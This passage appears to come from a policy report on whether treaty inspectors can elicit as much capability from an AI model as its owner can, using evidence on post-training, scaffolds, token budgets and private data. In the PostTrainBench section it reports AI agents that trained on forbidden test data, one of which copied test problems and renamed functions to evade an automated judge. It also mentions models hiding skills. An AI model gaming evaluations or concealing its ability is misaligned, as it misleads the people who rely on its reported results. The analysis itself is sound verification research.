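An owner would probably complete its reasoning training before the inspectors arrived, so inspectors who received the finished model would already have part of this gain. To get the rest, they would have to let the model think for longer. Using the Claude models, Epoch AI attributes the gain about equally to the training and to the longer thinking, which increased the amount of text the model wrote by 10 to 20 times. In an example from the post *How Well Does RL Scale?*, training helped when the length of reasoning stayed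 the same, but much more of the improvement came from chains of thought about 30 times as long.

Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain. For instance, they assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is just Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed in those terms. The newest models they cover have also since been replaced. A comment under *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of* points out that Epoch AI has no accurate training-compute figures for recent closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which makes newer estimates difficult.

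In an inspection, the owner could supply C by declaring the compute it used. To estimate C', the inspectors would also need the scores of related models trained with different amounts of compute, and the owner would hold most of those. Inspectors with their own frontier models could use those instead, but the gain is defined relative to a family of models, and extra training might affect the owner's family differently.

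### Is post-training still cheap?

The finding that fine-tuning costs under 1% as much as pre-training no longer holds at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that until about September 2024, developers of most language models used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Reasoning training has since raised post-training's share. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* puts the cost of reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model comparable to o1, at about $1 million, or 20% of the cost of pre-training its base model. OpenAI's o3, released four months after o1, used ten times as much training compute, and Epoch AI thinks this figure refers to the reasoning stage.

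Some good reasoning models used far less compute for reinforcement learning. By the same estimates, it took under 1% of the pre-training compute for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and under 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. But both companies had first fine-tuned their models on examples written by other reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini respectively, so they relied on training that other developers had already done. An inspector with few resources could do the same if a stronger model was available to learn from. Davidson and colleagues say that an earlier version of this technique cannot improve the largest existing models, because there is no better model to teach them. An inspector examining the most capable model in the world would have the same problem.

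Post-training compute has risen further in 2026, at least in coding. Cursor, which makes programming software, announced in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that post-training the model took more compute than pre-training its base model. Cursor built its later Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor reports that 85% of the compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. If the total includes Moonshot's original training, Cursor used nearly six times as much compute as Moonshot had. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, some of Cursor's compute went to further pre-training on code rather than reinforcement learning.

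Experiments on small models also suggest that spending a large share of compute on reinforcement learning can be efficient. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimated the best split of a fixed compute budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for models with 50 million parameters to about 28% for models with 680 million. Frontier models are vastly larger, so the trend may not continue to their scale.

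Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, cost about $500 million. If pre-training a model cost that much, post-training would cost $5 million at 1% of the pre-training cost, $100 million at DeepSeek-R1's 20%, and $500 million at parity. An international agency inspecting the model might find $5 million but would struggle to find $500 million. These figures cover improving a model once and exclude the experiments beforehand.

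Inspectors would have to pay only for post-training that the owner could still add, because the model they receive already includes what the owner has done. Prompts and scaffolds require no training and a short fine-tuning run is cheap, so even a poor inspector can try those, but it may stop too early. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a model mostly learned from a short run to present its answers in the expected format. About 86% of the strengthening of its internal features happened in the first 50 steps, and progress then appeared to level off. Another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even under marking that was lenient about format. An inspector with money for only the short run would have recorded 30% and had good reason to think the model had reached its limit.

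## How much more does a developer's post-training achieve than an outsider's?

Few experiments have measured both what a developer's post-training adds to a model and what an outsider can add. METR ran an early one in 2024 on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are now outdated. METR wanted to estimate roughly how much safety margin an evaluator should add to a measured capability, in case the developer keeps improving the model after the test or someone steals the weights and improves the model elsewhere.

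### METR's 2024 experiment

METR collected 195 tasks in 12 families. An agent (a model in a scaffold) might have to repair a faulty server, build a small website to a specification, copy a simple online game, or answer a difficult science question after searching the web. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens (fragments of text), a limit METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needs.

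To isolate OpenAI's contribution, METR tested three versions of GPT-4: the base model straight from pre-training, the version OpenAI first released, and the June 2023 update. All three used the same basic scaffold, which let them run commands and short programs. The base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks and the June version on 30%. METR saw an improvement of about the same size when it replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold.

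METR then tried to get more out of the June version with three further scaffolds. One used OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls. Another added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a copy of the model that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings picked the best. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%. Both figures had an error of about 6 points either way, and the gain was not statistically significant. If the two errors were independent, the true gain could be anything from about zero to about 16 points.

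METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's interface, which offered supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning and probably adjusted only a small number of weights. METR thought full access might give substantially better results. It also did not try some obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations. On the other hand, METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so 5% is probably too low, and the way it chose tasks may have exaggerated the differences between agents. The tasks were also a poor guide to dangerous skills, because question answering and reasoning made up about three-fifths of the score and cybersecurity made up 2%.

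The figures fit two explanations. METR may have elicited poorly because it lacked OpenAI's data, staff and access to the weights. Or OpenAI may have left little to elicit, in which case OpenAI couldn't have added much more either. METR took the result as tentative evidence that dramatic improvements are hard to get from a model already competently trained as an agent, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

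The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because METR started with a model that OpenAI had already post-trained. To tell them apart, METR would have had to post-train the base model itself, or OpenAI would have had to post-train the June version further. Later developments, such as the improvement from GPT-4o to o1 in Epoch AI's comparison, suggest that models of that period did have room to improve. But METR had no means of attempting the reinforcement learning behind that improvement.

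An inspector therefore can't use METR's 8 points as a value for D, the most that the owner could add to the inspector's result. Those points are what one outsider added with modest effort and restricted access. OpenAI also gave METR compute credits and technical support, which a rival state's inspectors could hardly expect.

The rise from 5% to 30% also matters to inspectors because their results depend heavily on which version of the model they receive. If the owner handed over a base model, the inspectors would have to do all the post-training themselves, and if they put in as little work on it as METR did, they might conclude that the model could do almost nothing. A poor scaffold can also lower a model's performance. Two popular open-source agents that METR tried did noticeably worse than METR's own basic scaffold with the same model.

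### Starting from the same base model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) compared post-training by developers and outsiders starting from the same base models. It used four small open base models, with 1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters, whose developers had also released post-trained versions. The outsiders were AI agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. An agent received one base model and one benchmark, and had ten hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip to raise the model's score. It could search the web, but had to find its own data and write its own training code.

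Chip time cost about $30 per attempt. Developers' post-training takes thousands of GPU-hours, hundreds of times as much chip time, and expert teams who can try many approaches. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. The base model solved none of the 20 problems in a first check. Claude began training it on about 203,000 examples, but the job ran out of time after nearly six hours, when it was 38% done. Claude started again with 20,000 examples, which gave a score of 28.7%, and a final training run with 30,000 raised the score to 37.3%.

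The table shows average scores across the four base models. The "examples" column shows scores from putting a few worked examples in a plain-text prompt, without training. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score of the agents.

| Benchmark | Base model (%) | Base model with examples (%) | Claude Opus 4.6's training (%) | Developers' versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
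| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

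Rank and colleagues give more weight to benchmarks on which the developers' post-training added fewer points, so the weighted average shows what share of the developers' improvement an agent matched, with each benchmark counting equally. Opus 4.6 gained 15.7 points where the developers had gained 43.6, or 36% as much. The later version of *PostTrainBench* on the ICML machine-learning conference's website reports a score of 27.9% for its best agent, which would be about 47% of the developers' improvement if the base models' score is unchanged.

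These shares overstate what the agents' training achieved, because the examples alone brought the average to 18.1%. Opus 4.6's lead of 5 points over that figure comes entirely from function calling, where a model must write a correctly formed request to another program. On the other six benchmarks combined, ten hours of training did slightly worse than a few examples. Some lower-ranked agents did better on particular tests, with GPT-5.2 reaching 55.9% on school mathematics and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reaching 42.4% on programming. Results also varied widely between runs. GPT-5.2's average for function calling was 52.5%, with a standard deviation of about 41 points, so an inspector who trained a model once might get a very unrepresentative result.

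In three cases, a model trained by an agent outscored the developer's own version. On function calling, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's release, and an agent trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's. The third gap, 33% to 31% for Gemma-3-4B on the science questions, is too small to mean much, because with 448 questions each score has a standard error of about 2 points.

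The two function-calling results are stronger evidence. Rank and colleagues attribute them to a difference in aims, since Google was building a model for many uses while the agent was training for one. A developer's general release can therefore perform well below the model's potential on a particular task, and a small amount of targeted training can reveal the gap, which is encouraging for an inspector with few resources. But an owner can also target its training, so comparing an outsider's specialised model with the developer's general one understates what the developer could achieve.

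Some of the agents' scores may also come from cheating. The rules forbade training on the test questions, and another AI model checked each run for violations. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent behind the 89%, trained three of the four base models on the function-calling test itself. Rank and colleagues gave any run they caught the base model's score, so the 89% should come from a clean run, but they acknowledge that their automated judge may miss cases. When they extended the study to more agents, the judge flagged 23 violations. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs, and in one case it copied test problems and changed the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. An inspector who relied on such an agent might report a skill that the model doesn't have. The score would then not even be a valid lower bound on the model's ability, and the inspector could accuse an owner who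 had complied.

The benchmark represents a state inspection with a very weak inspector and a moderately strong owner. A rival state would bring its own specialists and far more than one chip, but it would also have to inspect a far larger model, on which ten hours with one chip would achieve little. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell University, Lambert (2026) warned that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly coming to require more resources than many researchers have.

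### Why agents stall on harder tasks

More time might not have helped the agents much. Average scores reached 10–12% after an hour, and Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours. When Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, agents often stopped well before the 10-hour mark.

Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, looked for the cause in the records of 1,338 PostTrainBench runs. They distinguish an agent's strategy from its execution. The strategy consists of the training algorithm, the source of the data and the order of the training stages, while execution covers everything else, including bug fixes, data formats and settings such as the learning rate. Let V be the score an agent reaches while keeping to its first strategy s, V\*(s) the best score that strategy could give, and V\* the best score under any strategy. Then the shortfall has two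 parts:

V\* − V = (V\* − V\*(s)) + (V\*(s) − V).

Better execution can reduce only the second part, because the first stays the same until the agent changes strategy. The agents almost never did this, changing strategy in only 74 of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs (2.1%). The starting strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually began with supervised fine-tuning of all the weights, and Codex CLI with methods that train only a small number of them.

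Lim and colleagues tested whether help would change this, using Opus 4.6 and the base model Qwen3-1.7B, with ten hours on four A800 chips. They gave the agent a journal of its own experiments, a library of advice on training methods, and a second agent that examined the trained models and suggested improvements. The programming score rose from 32.0% to 62.8%, against 66.5% for the official version. The school mathematics score rose from 64.7% to 77.3%, against an official 88.7%. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the unaided agent's model solved one, the best run with extra help and computation solved only two, and the official version solved 10.

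Even with all this help, the agent kept to its strategy. It adopted all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. On the programming task, the second agent repeatedly recommended reinforcement learning, and the first agent wrote a script for it but never ran it.

A person could get the agent to switch strategies by naming a specific alternative. For each benchmark, Lim and colleagues returned to the middle of a completed run, told the agent which strategy to adopt, and let it use the remaining time. Each redirected run beat the original, by up to 17.44 points on school mathematics. When they asked the agent to reconsider without naming an alternative, it reaffirmed its existing strategy. Approving a strategy before training worked less well, because the agent then stuck to that strategy too.

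These experiments used one small model and one redirected run per benchmark, and the researchers chose when to redirect each run and which new strategy to use. The results show that a better strategy existed, but not how often a person would find it. Newer agents do not obviously solve the problem. In preliminary runs, Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 were less reliable than Opus 4.6, either because their results varied widely or because they trained on test data.

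An inspector short of engineers could use AI agents for much of the routine work of post-training. An experienced person may still be needed to decide when a method has reached its limit and which one to try next. The owner's engineers probably have that experience with this very model, since they will have seen some strategies fail on earlier versions.

### Recovering a skill and teaching a new one

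Programming scores in these experiments almost reached the developer's level, while scores in competition mathematics barely changed. One possible reason is that training can either recover a skill that the model learned in pre-training but doesn't normally show, or teach a skill that the model lacks.

The base models scored 8.5% on PostTrainBench's multiple-choice science questions, where guessing would score 25%. A lack of scientific knowledge alone can't explain a score below chance. Rank and colleagues say base models often fail because they give answers in the wrong format, and they expect agents to reach an average of around 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. Approaching the developers' 50% probably takes more, such as learning from a stronger model, reinforcement learning or a new method.

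Prompting can show that a skill is already present, because it doesn't change the model's weights. Worked examples raised the base models' score in school mathematics from 20.4% to 45.0%. But failed prompting doesn't show that a skill is absent. In function calling, examples raised the score only from 1.5% to 1.7%, while a short training run raised it to 75.9%. The models may have needed little more than practice with the format. Either way, an inspector with black-box access would have recorded a failure.

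An inspector who is allowed to fine-tune the model has a good chance of recovering skills, because this takes modest data and computing power. In Harack and colleagues' example of a password-protected skill, further training only has to make the model use the skill without the password. The owner can do the same, but its extra resources help little, because recovery can't go beyond what the model has already learned.

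The owner's advantages matter most in teaching, which has no such limit. Suppose the owner's intelligence agency knows an unpublished way into a certain type of industrial control system. The model can't have learned the method from public text, but the agency can write examples of it and train the model on them. The inspectors can't do this because they have never seen the technique. They might correctly report that the model can't break into such a system, and the owner could teach it to do so the following week.

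In practice, the boundary between the two depends on how many attempts a party can afford, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model succeeds at a task once in a thousand attempts, an inspector who makes 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing any success, and will usually conclude that the model lacks the skill and would have to be taught it from scratch. An owner who makes 10,000 attempts can expect about ten successes and can train the model to repeat them.

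### Do leading models still have large unused capabilities?

AI researchers disagree about whether the best existing methods already bring out nearly everything a model can do. If they do, a capable inspector who applies them must be able to elicit nearly as much as the owner.

Some people argue from history that models still have many capabilities nobody has elicited. When GPT-3 appeared in 2020, nobody knew most of what users later found it could do. Companies have since moved from each model to the next so quickly that they never explored any of them fully. Better prompts, scaffolds, fine-tuning and study of a model's internals may each still bring out more. Nobody can name the missing capabilities today, but that is weak evidence that they don't exist, because nobody could have named the later discoveries in advance either. On this view, an inspector has to match what engineers will be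 able to elicit over the next several years, as well as what they can elicit today.

Sceptics reply that the reserve has probably shrunk or stayed about the same since GPT-4. Developers now use large-scale reinforcement learning, which should bring out most of the easily reached ability on the kinds of task they train for. The sceptics think that when leading models fail to understand an unfamiliar program or fix a difficult bug, they lack the ability, and no scaffold will supply it. They accept that very heavy use of inference compute could produce results 6 to 12 months early, but only at a much higher cost. Some also cite METR's small gain over OpenAI's post-training, although this is weak support because METR had limited access.

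The disagreement is sharpest over tasks that developers haven't trained models to do. METR noted that dangerous capabilities may be less similar to what OpenAI had optimised for, which would leave more room for easy improvements. Developers have stronger commercial reasons to train models to write software than to train them to run a shop or use an ordinary desktop. A model's mistakes at running a shop or using a desktop may therefore be due more to a lack of training than to inability.

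Inspectors could use the sceptics' suggestion of looking at how well a model does on tasks it has trained for heavily, then assuming it could do equally well on neglected ones. If an owner had kept computer intrusion out of the model's training, inspectors could assume that the model might become as good at intrusion as it already is at programming tasks of similar difficulty. This would give them an estimate of D that doesn't depend on their own skill at teaching intrusion. The method requires a way to compare difficulty across the two fields, and it fails if the model is hiding its ability at both. A model might also become better at the neglected task than at the familiar one, particularly if the owner has unusual data to train it on.

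A more direct test would apply today's methods to a model from a year or 18 months ago. If the old model came close to today's best models, much of its capability must have gone unused at the time. If it fell far short, most of the progress since then must have come from the newer models themselves. The owner can best run this test because it holds the old weights and knows which methods its engineers had tried.

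## Do scaffolds and inference compute favour the owner?

An inspector can build scaffolds and use more inference compute even with only black-box access, but the owner knows the model better and has the resources for longer runs. Experimental results vary widely on how much this matters.

### Developers' tools against general scaffolds

In February 2026, METR tested whether models perform better in their developers' own coding tools than in METR's general-purpose scaffolds. It measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, where copies of the model propose several actions, rate them and carry out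 the best one.

Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. A bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on which tasks happened to be in the test. It repeatedly draws a new set of tasks at random from the original set, with some tasks repeated and others left out, and recalculates the result each time. The 50.7% means that slightly different sets of tasks would have favoured each scaffold about equally often, not that Claude Code won 50.7% of the tasks. The 14.5% suggests that Triframe did better than Codex, but the difference is not significant by the usual standard, which requires a figure below 2.5% or above 97.5%. Neither percentage shows how large the difference was.

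METR also checked whether its set-up had limited the performance of the developers' tools. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens per task in both scaffolds, and its results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at that budget. When METR raised the budget to 32 million, the time horizon barely changed.

The test could still understate an owner's advantage. Programmers mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, but METR's tasks ran without a person. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering more help, though there was no user to reply. METR also used the ordinary GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, a version adapted to that tool. METR doubted that the adapted version would more than double the time horizon, but that still leaves room for a considerable gain. Both tools are also public products, whereas a state that wanted to break into networks could build a scaffold for that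 purpose and keep it secret.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's leading model scored 62.7% in September 2026 with the organisation's standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter.

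With the standard harness, only the notes Astra wrote carried over from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's private reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders. When the record grew long, it used compaction, which replaces older material with a summary.

The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the lower-scoring one, so the higher score didn't take more computing power. In the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the settings allowed, while in the adapter it never scored below 96%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning turned off than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning.

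ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the comparable figure because the standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. If each model ran in its maker's software, a ranking would partly compare the software. News reports, including one of TNW's own, mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. An inspector wants to know how much the owner can get from one model, so fairness between models doesn't matter, and 62.7% is a lower bound far below what OpenAI achieved with its own settings.

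OpenAI had run into the same problem with Sol in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC Prize's harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote a sixth as much.

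Any OpenAI customer can turn on both settings, so the gap didn't depend on a secret technique. Outsiders may also be able to build a substitute. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims to have raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 from 30.16% to 99.95%, though the two scores may come from different sets of games. In a state inspection, the owner would decide whether its interface offered such settings. If the interface neither kept the model's reasoning nor showed it, inspectors with black-box access couldn't build a scaffold that saved it.

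### How much do scaffolds matter on other tasks?

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on benchmarks in programming, web use and science. Most models ran both in a general scaffold and in one designed for the benchmark. In the most extreme cases, the specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy as the general one at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so the saving in these cases equals roughly two years of progress.

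With price and benchmark controlled for, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model did. This result depends on which scaffolds and models were in the data. All the gains are measured against one general scaffold, and the specialised scaffolds may work poorly outside their own benchmarks. An inspector can also spend more to make up for a difference in cost, but it can't always make up for a difference in accuracy that way.

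On GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks such as web research and reading files, a specialised scaffold made some models more accurate and others less accurate. An inspector that perfected its scaffold on its own country's model therefore could not assume that the scaffold would suit the owner's model.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison. Five models attempted 139 GAIA questions three times each in three scaffolds: ReAct, a team of a planner, an actor and a rater, and a planner followed by an executor. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the team. This 28-point gap was the largest for any model, while GPT-5.5's scores on the same questions differed by only 6 points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but Opus 4.7 was the strongest Anthropic model tested.

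The 28-point gap excludes attempts that failed because of a software fault affecting Anthropic's models. Counting those attempts as wrong halves the gap to 14 points. ReAct had different tools from the other two scaffolds, with a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. The other two shared tools and helped Opus by similar amounts overall, so the tools may account for much of the difference. Starace also ran every model with reasoning mode off, which an inspector looking for the best performance would not do.

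*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) found little benefit from elaborate scaffolds. Its agents entered past machine-learning competitions, with up to 24 hours on one chip. The researchers added parts of a scaffold in turn while keeping the model, hardware and time the same. Giving the model a command line and access to files, instead of having it write a complete program in a single reply, had by far the largest effect. Adding search strategies, helper agents and parallel teams after that brought no statistically significant gain. With the open model GLM 5.2, a plain agent working in one long session won medals in 62.5% of the competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best of four published scaffolds.

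Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that training as coding agents has taught strong models to do the work that elaborate scaffolds once did for them. They didn't test this explanation, which would require varying that training while keeping the rest of the model the same. They do report that a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, had a higher average in one of the elaborate harnesses, but the uncertainty ranges for its medal rates overlapped. The measured result doesn't depend on the explanation, but it covers only open models and published harnesses, and some of its uncertainty ranges are wide enough to hide a modest benefit, so an owner's private scaffold could still help.

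These findings are consistent if most of the benefit comes from a few essentials, such as a command line, suitable tools and a memory of earlier work. METR's ReAct and the plain agent let a model run commands and see the results, and more elaborate software added little. ARC Prize's standard harness kept much less of the model's earlier thinking, and the gap there was very large. An inspector with few engineers can therefore probably match a developer's public tools on ordinary programming tasks if its scaffold has the essentials. But an inadequate scaffold can easily make a model look weaker than it is, and even OpenAI was puzzled by Sol's low scores until its staff examined the attempts.

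### Training the model and the scaffold together

The owner can also fit the model to its scaffold, which is known as joint optimisation. It runs the model inside the scaffold during reinforcement learning, so that training strengthens whatever works with those tools and that form of memory. Engineers then change the scaffold where the model still fails, and train the model again. Let P(θ, s) be the performance of a model with weights θ in scaffold s. The owner can vary both, and looks for

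max P(θ, s) over θ and s.

Let θ\* and s\* be the best pair of weights and scaffold the owner finds. An inspector that may not train the model receives θ\* and can vary only the scaffold, so it will measure performance below P(θ\*, s\*) unless it finds a scaffold as good as s\*. The owner can remove this disadvantage by sharing s\* too. But the owner could later train the model for another scaffold, and the inspector can't measure the resulting gain just by changing scaffolds.

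An outsider with the weights can do the same at considerable expense, as Cursor did when it trained Moonshot's open model for its own programming agent.

The benefit of joint optimisation is hard to isolate. OpenAI trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction, and Sol and Astra did much worse without them. But any model might do worse after losing its memory, whatever its training. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic gains from training Claude inside Claude Code. They found exceptionally high scores for that combination on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research, though they say they can't determine why from their data. METR found no such advantage for Opus 4.5 on its tasks. Joint optimisation may help mainly on tasks like those in training. If so, an owner that trained a model and a scaffold together for intrusion would gain most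 on intrusion.

Stronger models may depend less on scaffolds that people design. When ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, Astra wrote planners, search programs and models of the game as it played. Gundlach and colleagues consider that future models might build whatever tools they need, but they expect scaffolds to remain at least as important as they are now.

### What a smaller token budget misses

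*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the company Irregular, tested how much a larger token budget helps models with computer intrusion. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled.

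If the 8% figure also held for the 100 practice networks in the treaty example, inspectors who stopped at 10 million tokens would miss 8 of them. In their test the model might get into 45 networks, and they would report no violation. With 50 million tokens, the owner's model would get into 53, which is over the limit of 50.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* also expresses the effect as a time horizon, this time the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The best models' horizon on intrusion tasks was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. An inspector with the smaller budget would have underestimated the horizon by a factor of seven. That inspector would also have reported that no model could complete "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, because models needed at least 30 million tokens to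 finish it.

On AISI's intrusion tasks and METR's software tasks, the number of tokens a model needed rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. Tasks that take a person an hour needed millions of tokens, and AISI expects week-long tasks to need billions. A fixed token budget therefore runs out first on the longest tasks, which may include those most important to an agreement. Newer models also gained more from large budgets than older ones, so a limit adequate for last year's model may be too low for this year's.

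AISI acknowledges that its 2.5-million-token limit and simple scaffold understate what models can do. It keeps the limit because, without one, the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. Like ARC Prize's standard harness, the limit makes models easier to compare, but an inspector trying to find the most a model can do shouldn't adopt it.

Larger token budgets were affordable in these tests. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 100 networks would cost about $5,000, although longer tasks and more expensive models would cost more.

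On some other tasks, the extra compute achieves little. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI more tokens than evaluators usually allow. The table shows the average gain over the usual token budget or, where that budget is a range, over the top of the range.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
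|---|---|---|---|
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Advanced mathematics (FrontierMath) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Command-line tasks (TerminalBench) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied greatly between models. The two programming benchmarks improved little partly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%. On HealthBench, more than 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference.

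Models also benefited from learning whether an answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit further answers added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. An owner with a reliable way to check results, such as a laboratory where it can test a chemical procedure, could therefore get more from the same number of tokens than an inspector without one. Network intrusion usually provides its own feedback, because the model can tell whether it got into the next machine.

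A richer owner's advantage probably doesn't keep growing at the same rate. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The agents kept improving as their budgets grew, but beyond a certain point each tenfold increase helped less than the one before. The paper compares this with making many independent attempts and keeping the best. Each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so a party that makes ten times as many attempts as another has the best one 10 times out of 11. Those odds are the same for every tenfold increase, while the agents' gains shrank.

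*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found stricter limits in ten leading models. Their performance levelled off in longer runs, and when they made several attempts in parallel, they could not reliably pick out a correct answer they had produced. But the experiments left out methods that compress the record of earlier work, which AISI used to keep its long runs going, so the scaffolds may have caused part of the levelling off.

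### Which tasks produce a large gap?

A large gap between the owner and an inspector with a small budget is most likely on tasks that take a skilled person many hours and let the model check its progress, because extra tokens keep helping on these tasks. On short questions with no reliable way to check the answer, such as those in HealthBench, a much larger budget may give the owner almost no advantage.

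The scaffold matters most when a model has to build up an understanding over many steps and has nowhere else to keep it. In programming tasks, the model's work is saved in files, which even a simple scaffold preserves. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra's understanding of a game existed only in its reasoning and notes. This may be why a simple scaffold was enough in METR's tests but performed so badly in ARC Prize's. An inspector's scaffold could also perform badly if it lacks unusual tools or formats that the owner has trained the model to use.

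Breaking into a well-defended network takes many hours, gives clear feedback, and requires the model to remember what it has learned about the target. An inspector who used a basic scaffold and a small budget could therefore badly underestimate the model. The inspector could close much of this gap cheaply, since command-line access and compaction are widely available and 50 million tokens cost at most tens of dollars in AISI's tests. The owner's lasting advantage would come from a secret scaffold and a model trained to use it. We can't estimate the size of that advantage from the company evidence, because these comparisons used tools and settings that were also available to outsiders.

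## What do the owner's private data and domain experts add?

An owner can also withhold data and experts from its inspectors. In the treaty example, the owner's intelligence agency may hold a list of unpublished software flaws, records of its past operations, and staff who have spent their careers breaking into networks. Inspectors who buy more tokens still won't have the owner's files.

### Asset gain

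Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind and the rest at the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe three main ways to improve a model's performance without a better base model. Inference gain comes from using more computing power while the model works. Systems gain comes from scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning for a narrow use. Asset gain comes from combining the model with restricted assets that its developers or testers lack, such as government-held expertise, classified data or specialised equipment. If r stands for the testers' resources and A for the asset, the asset gain is

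P(m, r + A) − P(m, r).

Goemans and colleagues are mainly concerned with a company that tests its own model before release and can't know what a government might later add to it. They note that only a few actors have such private data and domain experts. In an inspection, one of those actors owns the model, and the inspectors have to test it without the data or the experts. Goemans and colleagues also point to a growing number of partnerships between AI developers and national security institutions, so the owner may already have begun combining its data and experts with the model.

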